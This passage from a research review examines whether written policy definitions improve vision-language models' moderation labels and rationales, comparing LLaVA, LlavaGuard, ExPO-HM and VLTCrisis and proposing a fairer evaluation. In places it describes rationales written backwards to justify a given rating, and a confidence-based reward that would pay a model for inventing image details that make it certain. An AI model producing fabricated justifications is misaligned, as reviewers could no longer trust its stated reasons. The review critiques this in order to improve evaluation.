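| Label and explanation | 42.0 → 48.3 | 55.9 → 50.0 |
| Label and explanation, meme's words supplied | 39.8 → 60.5 | 59.3 → 49.6 |

The definition helped in six of the eight comparisons. It hurt the larger model whenever the prompt also asked for an explanation, the combination most relevant to rationales.

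Some of these changes have little to do with understanding. Half of the memes in the hate collection were hateful, and with the simplest prompt the smaller model scored 50% accuracy and an F1 of 33.3, which is the result of giving every meme the same label. Much of its gain may come from no longer doing this. The larger model came close to doing the same when it received the definition and had to explain its answer, with 50.5% accuracy and an F1 of 36.9. The models also sampled their replies with a fair amount of randomness, so small differences in scores mean little.

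The definitions varied in quality. The definition of "hateful" lists protected characteristics and kinds of attack, but "not hateful" is defined circularly, as a meme that "is not hateful and follows social norms". "Harmful" covers anything with the potential to harm a person, an organisation, a community or society, so a strict reader could apply it to most jokes about a politician. Rizwan and colleagues scored only the labels, so their results don't show whether a definition made the explanations more accurate.

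Bates, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *A Template Is All You Meme*, tested label descriptions on LLaVA as a side experiment. Their main interest was in meme templates, which are familiar pictures or phrases that people reuse with new words. They collected more than 5,200 templates from the website Know Your Meme, along with users' notes on what each one means. In the main test, LLaVA received the words printed on a meme but not the picture, plus three worked examples:

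| Task | Meme's words | With label descriptions | With template information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive or not | 49.0 | 45.0 | 56.4 |
| Sentiment | 27.3 | 27.7 | 31.1 |
| Type of emotion or message | 71.3 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Type of figurative language | 22.8 | 23.0 | 25.4 |
| Misogynous or not | 47.7 | 49.4 | 56.8 |
| Type of misogyny | 34.2 | 33.8 | 37.3 |

Adding label descriptions raised scores slightly on four of the six tasks, although Bates and colleagues conclude that it hurts performance. The clearest harm was on offensive memes, where descriptions cut LLaVA's F1 for the "offensive" label from 17.5 to 2.1 when it worked from the picture alone, so it almost stopped identifying offensive memes correctly. For classifying types of misogyny, descriptions raised the score from 35.1 to 37.0 when LLaVA had both the picture and the words. The table's last column is hard to compare with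 the middle one because the paper presents the steps as cumulative, but its detailed results list at least three of the best runs without label descriptions.

In one of its printed replies about figurative language, LLaVA chose a reasonable category but gave a false reason for it. It classed a meme's words "I once was blind but now I see" as an allusion, and named the source as a popular song called "I used to be blind". The line comes from the hymn "Amazing Grace", and even a perfect definition of "allusion" wouldn't correct that mistake.

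Some prompts still use labels without defining them. *Learn Before You Judge* (2026), for example, tests hateful-meme detection with a prompt that asks "Is it hateful?" and requires a yes or no, but doesn't define hate.

### LlavaGuard's written policy

LlavaGuard is a LLaVA-style model trained to apply a written policy to images. It builds on *Llama Guard* (2023), a safeguard for text conversations that separates the list of risk categories from the guidelines that define what is acceptable in each. In *LlavaGuard* (2024), Helff, Friedrich and colleagues wrote such guidelines for nine kinds of image, including hate, violence, nudity and self-harm.

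Each category has a list of things an image "should not" contain and a list of things it "can" contain. Under weapons and substance abuse, for example, an image should not show illegal weapons with the intent to promote violence, but it can show weapons in a legal and safe setting. Users can move an item from one list to the other, or allow a whole category. Users in a country where cannabis is legal could therefore use the same model with a different policy.

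LlavaGuard outputs a rating ("safe" or "unsafe"), then a category, then a rationale, so the rationale justifies a rating the model has already given. The category identifies the relevant part of the policy, and the rationale should connect the picture to the wording of that part. The format has no "unclear" option, so for a picture like the ironing photograph, the model would have to decide whether the taxi was moving.

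People labelled the images with ratings and categories, and the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA then wrote training rationales to fit those labels. Helff and colleagues did this because rationales written without such guidance were often incoherent or ignored the policy. When they altered the policy to allow a category, LLaVA wrote a two-sentence description of the image, and they added a standard statement that the policy permits such content, with wording that depended only on the category.

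One of their examples shows the risk of working back from an answer. The rationale first describes a person holding a bottle of alcohol, then claims that the image promotes drinking, which the policy forbids, and finally describes the person as consuming alcohol. Holding a bottle is weak evidence of promoting or consuming alcohol, but LLaVA already had the rating to justify, and showing a bottle would not by itself violate the policy.

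The training greatly improved the ratings on 824 test samples. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on safe and on unsafe images:

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Unsafe images caught | Policy exception score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision (7B) | 60.8% | 29.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 56.0% | 77.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision (11B) | 50.3% | 0.6% | 66.9% |
| LlavaGuard (0.5B) | 88.7% | 86.7% | 87.1% |
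| LlavaGuard (7B) | 90.8% | 91.4% | 89.9% |

The last column is meant to measure whether a model follows a changed policy. A policy exception is an unsafe image whose category the altered policy allows, so the right answer becomes "safe". If E is the share of exceptions that a model gets right and A is its balanced accuracy, then:

policy exception score = 2 × E × A / (E + A)

Working backwards from the table gives an E of 89% for the larger LlavaGuard, 72% for LLaVA-OneVision and 100% for Llama Guard 3 Vision. Llama Guard 3 Vision called nearly every image safe, so it got every exception right without having to follow the policy. Its final score of 66.9% is slightly higher than LLaVA-OneVision's. A stricter test would show a model the same image under both policies and give credit only if it got both ratings right.

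### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

No published study appears to have scored LLaVA's free rationales against those of a definition-guided system on the same inputs. Helff and colleagues came closest when they gave LLaVA and LlavaGuard four unsafe images from the test set, each under the normal policy and under one that allowed the content. LLaVA identified what was in the images but made little use of the policy, and it mostly kept its rating when the policy changed. LlavaGuard changed its rating and its rationale each time.

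The researchers describe LlavaGuard's rationales as much better, but they compared them by reading examples and didn't score them for grounding or faithfulness. Both models received the written policy, so the comparison shows what training on a policy added to having one in the prompt. It can't show how either would compare with LLaVA given only a label.

A larger comparison covered only ratings and categories. Of the 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet, LLaVA rated about 23,000 unsafe and LlavaGuard about 20,000, but LLaVA flagged only 22% of the images that LlavaGuard flagged. LLaVA also placed most of the images it flagged in the hate category. Nobody labelled the full dataset by hand, so the 22% measures agreement between the models, not LLaVA's accuracy.

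Helff et al. asked three colleagues to review LlavaGuard's assessments of 105 images each. The reviewers agreed with 88% of the ratings, 87% of the categories and 81% of the rationales. However, they first judged each assessment as a whole and examined its parts only if they had marked it incorrect. A reviewer who agreed with the rating could easily have missed a false detail in the rationale, so the 81% figure is probably too high.

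### Training with a policy manual

Later systems go further in training a model on the policy itself. In *ExPO-HM*, Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out that human moderators study a detailed manual rather than learning only from examples marked yes or no. They also report that earlier systems that explained a meme before classifying it did worse than those that only classified it. The explanations often missed the target of the attack or the rule it broke.

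ExPO-HM trains Qwen2.5-VL in two stages. The model first learns to assign detailed labels to memes, such as the group under attack, with a policy manual in the prompt. It then learns through reinforcement learning to write a rationale before each answer. This second stage starts with the detailed labels and adds the question of whether the meme is hateful halfway through. Including human-written explanations in the first stage made the results worse. The full method improved F1 by up to 15% over ordinary reinforcement learning and up to 17% over training on preferred and rejected responses.

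Part of the reward depends on how certain the model is after writing its rationale:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Each p is the probability of one possible answer. With natural logarithms, H is 0.06 if the model gives "yes" a probability of 99%, and 0.69 if it is evenly split between "yes" and "no". The model receives the full reward when it is certain and right, and a penalty when it is certain and wrong.

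This encourages rationales that lead to the right answer, whether or not they are true. If a model invented a swastika in a hateful meme and became certain that the meme was hateful, it would earn the full reward. Mei and colleagues also had a language model compare the rationales with human ones for the one collection that included them. This comparison can reveal when a rationale names the wrong target, but a small invented detail might have little effect on the result.

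The more recent *SingGuard* (2026) has a default policy covering more than 80 specific types of risk, which users can narrow, expand or add rules to when they run the model. Its training data pair examples with different versions of the policy and include labels for what the verdict would be if the rules changed. This is a sensible way to address LLaVA's tendency to keep its rating under a new policy. It would not by itself make the model's description of an image more accurate, because the image stays the same when the rules change.

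### Judging the rationale by the definition

A definition can also be used to grade rationales. *ConsisGuard* (2026), a text moderation system, counts a rationale as "policy-grounded" if it identifies the relevant risk, cites or paraphrases the right rule, and connects that rule to the input. A rationale that is generic, cites an irrelevant rule or doesn't explain why the rule applies is "weakly grounded".

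This catches vague reasons such as "the image could be dangerous". But "policy-grounded" is narrower than the usual meaning of "grounded". The reason "He is riding on the outside of a moving taxi, which the rule forbids" has all three parts even if the taxi is parked. Anyone using this scheme for images would still have to check separately whether the taxi is moving, just as the safety attribution score needs a separate score for visual facts.

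### VLTCrisis: marking evidence instead of writing reasons

In *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media*, Nguyen, Rudra and Nejdl (2026) present VLTCrisis, which sorts tweets about disasters into five fixed classes: infrastructure damage, affected individuals, rescue effort, other relevant information, and not humanitarian. The model learns these classes from labelled examples, without written definitions, and doesn't produce written reasons for its classifications.

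VLTCrisis works in two stages. The first marks the words that explain the class, which it learned to do from tweets where three people had marked such words. It then scores each image patch by how closely the patch's internal vector matches those of the marked words, so nobody has to mark the images. The second stage replaces the other words with asterisks, blurs the lower-scoring patches, and classifies what is left. For a tweet about a man standing near a damaged bridge after Hurricane Maria, VLTCrisis marked "a bridge washed out by rains carrying debris" and chose infrastructure damage as the class.

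The F1 score, averaged over the five classes, was 0.822 with both text and image. It fell to 0.691 without the text and 0.643 without the image, so both contributed. Some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar inputs, since the researchers replaced every word with an asterisk or blacked out the image. A similar classifier that gives no rationales scored 0.834, so marking the evidence lowered the score only slightly.

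VLTCrisis also did well on faithfulness. Removing the marked evidence greatly reduced its performance (comprehensiveness of 0.514), while keeping only that evidence reduced it slightly (sufficiency of 0.072). The appendix describes 0.822 as the score for the original text and image. If that is correct, the score from the marked evidence alone would be about 0.75, which is the fairer figure for a system that is supposed to decide from that evidence.

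The class averages are fragile because only 9 of the 955 test tweets were about affected individuals, but that class counts for a fifth of the score. VLTCrisis identified none of the affected-individuals tweets from Hurricanes Irma, Maria and Harvey.

As with any extracted rationale, readers have to work out the reason for themselves. When people saw only the marked words and patches, they chose the right class for 65% to 70% of the tweets. VLTCrisis also assumes that the text and image agree. If a tweet about a collapsed bridge came with an unrelated photograph, it could still mark whichever patches best matched "bridge", and the reader might take them as confirmation of the tweet.

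This study used LLaVA only to judge whether tweets matched their pictures. It gave them an average of 3.8 out of 5, and Qwen-VL gave them 4.1. The researchers compared VLTCrisis with GPT-4, which scored 0.673. However, GPT-4 received only a list of labels and one example, while VLTCrisis had trained on thousands of tweets, so the gap doesn't measure the value of fixed classes. The published scores for VLTCrisis and LlavaGuard come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the two systems.

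### A fair comparison

A fair test would use the same posts, the same written definitions and, where possible, the same base model. Five versions would separate the effects that existing studies mix together:

| Version | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Bare label, free rationale | The starting point |
| Bare label with unrelated text of the same length as the definition | The effect of a longer prompt |
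| Definition in the prompt | The effect of the definition |
| Definition in the prompt and in training | The effect of learning to apply it |
| Marked words and image regions, same categories | The effect of not writing reasons |

People would first label the posts using the same definitions, and both they and the models would need "unclear" as an option. The posts should include some whose image and caption don't match and some missing one or the other, because a system such as VLTCrisis would have an unfair advantage if every picture matched its text.

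Each rationale would then receive three separate scores. The label score would show whether the category was right. For grounding, people would check every statement about the image or caption, including those that no condition requires, such as the one about the suitcase. They would leave out statements about the policy, because a model could otherwise improve its grounding score by quoting the rules, which are in the prompt. The number of statements should appear beside the score, to allow for differences in length.

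To test faithfulness, the researchers would change whatever the rationale cites. They could remove the cited evidence from the picture and the caption, or reverse the cited part of the definition so that it allowed people to ride on moving vehicles. The answer should change if it depended on that evidence or rule. Both edits work for written reasons and marked evidence.

Label accuracy and rationale grounding need separate scores because one can improve without the other. Suppose a definition raised the number of correct labels from 60 to 80 out of 100 but left the number of fully grounded rationales at 55. At least 25 of the correct labels would come with a false or unsupported statement, compared with at least 5 before. Readers might trust these rationales more because the labels had improved.

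### Irony, culture and disputed cases

A fixed definition arguably suits weapons and nudity better than memes, whose meaning depends on tone and shared knowledge. The errors of the larger LLaVA-1.5 support this. Rizwan and colleagues examined 799 memes that the model misclassified even when given a definition and the meme's text. Many of those it wrongly labelled harmless combined a cheerful picture of a woman with words such as "sandwich maker". The definition of misogyny explicitly covered stereotypes and implicit attacks, so the model probably lacked the knowledge that "sandwich maker" is a sexist joke.

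Background knowledge can be supplied separately. Bates and colleagues give the example of "Is This a Pigeon?", a meme template that shows a character misidentifying a butterfly and is used to mock misunderstandings. In their main test, LLaVA scored best on all six tasks when given information about templates, while label descriptions made little difference on most tasks. The gains were modest, and nearly half of the misogyny memes they inspected had no relevant template. Still, the results suggest that a model needs both a rule and an explanation of what the meme refers to.

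Irony is harder because it can reverse the meaning of the evidence. LlavaGuard's policy on hate allows educational content and discussion of historical events, but it has no exception for satire. Someone could add one for posts that mock a hateful view instead of endorsing it, but the model would then need evidence of the poster's intent, which the meme often doesn't contain.

Making rules more objective can also change what they cover. One of the rules in CLUE forbids images of people with their legs spread more than 90 degrees. A model can check this more easily than "sexual content", but a photo of a gymnast might break the rule while a plainly sexual picture doesn't. Users can adjust the angle, but no angle would separate gymnastics from sexual content.

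The objection is weaker for disputed cases, because using bare labels doesn't avoid the disputes. Rizwan and colleagues thought many memes marked "not hateful" in the data were hateful and that LLaVA had classified them correctly. They formed this view while reviewing the model's errors, so it isn't independent evidence, but a written definition at least lets others check it. In one collection of offensive memes that Bates and colleagues used, agreement between annotators rose from 0.2–0.3 to 0.4–0.5 after the researchers consulted them.

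A definition can also settle which category takes priority when a tweet fits more than one. VLTCrisis assigned a tweet about hurricane victims growing weary in a Houston shelter to "affected individuals", but the reference label was "rescue effort". Both labels are reasonable, since the tweet mentions victims and a shelter. If a written rule counted shelters as rescue effort, the reference label would be correct, and a rationale could cite the word "shelter" as evidence.
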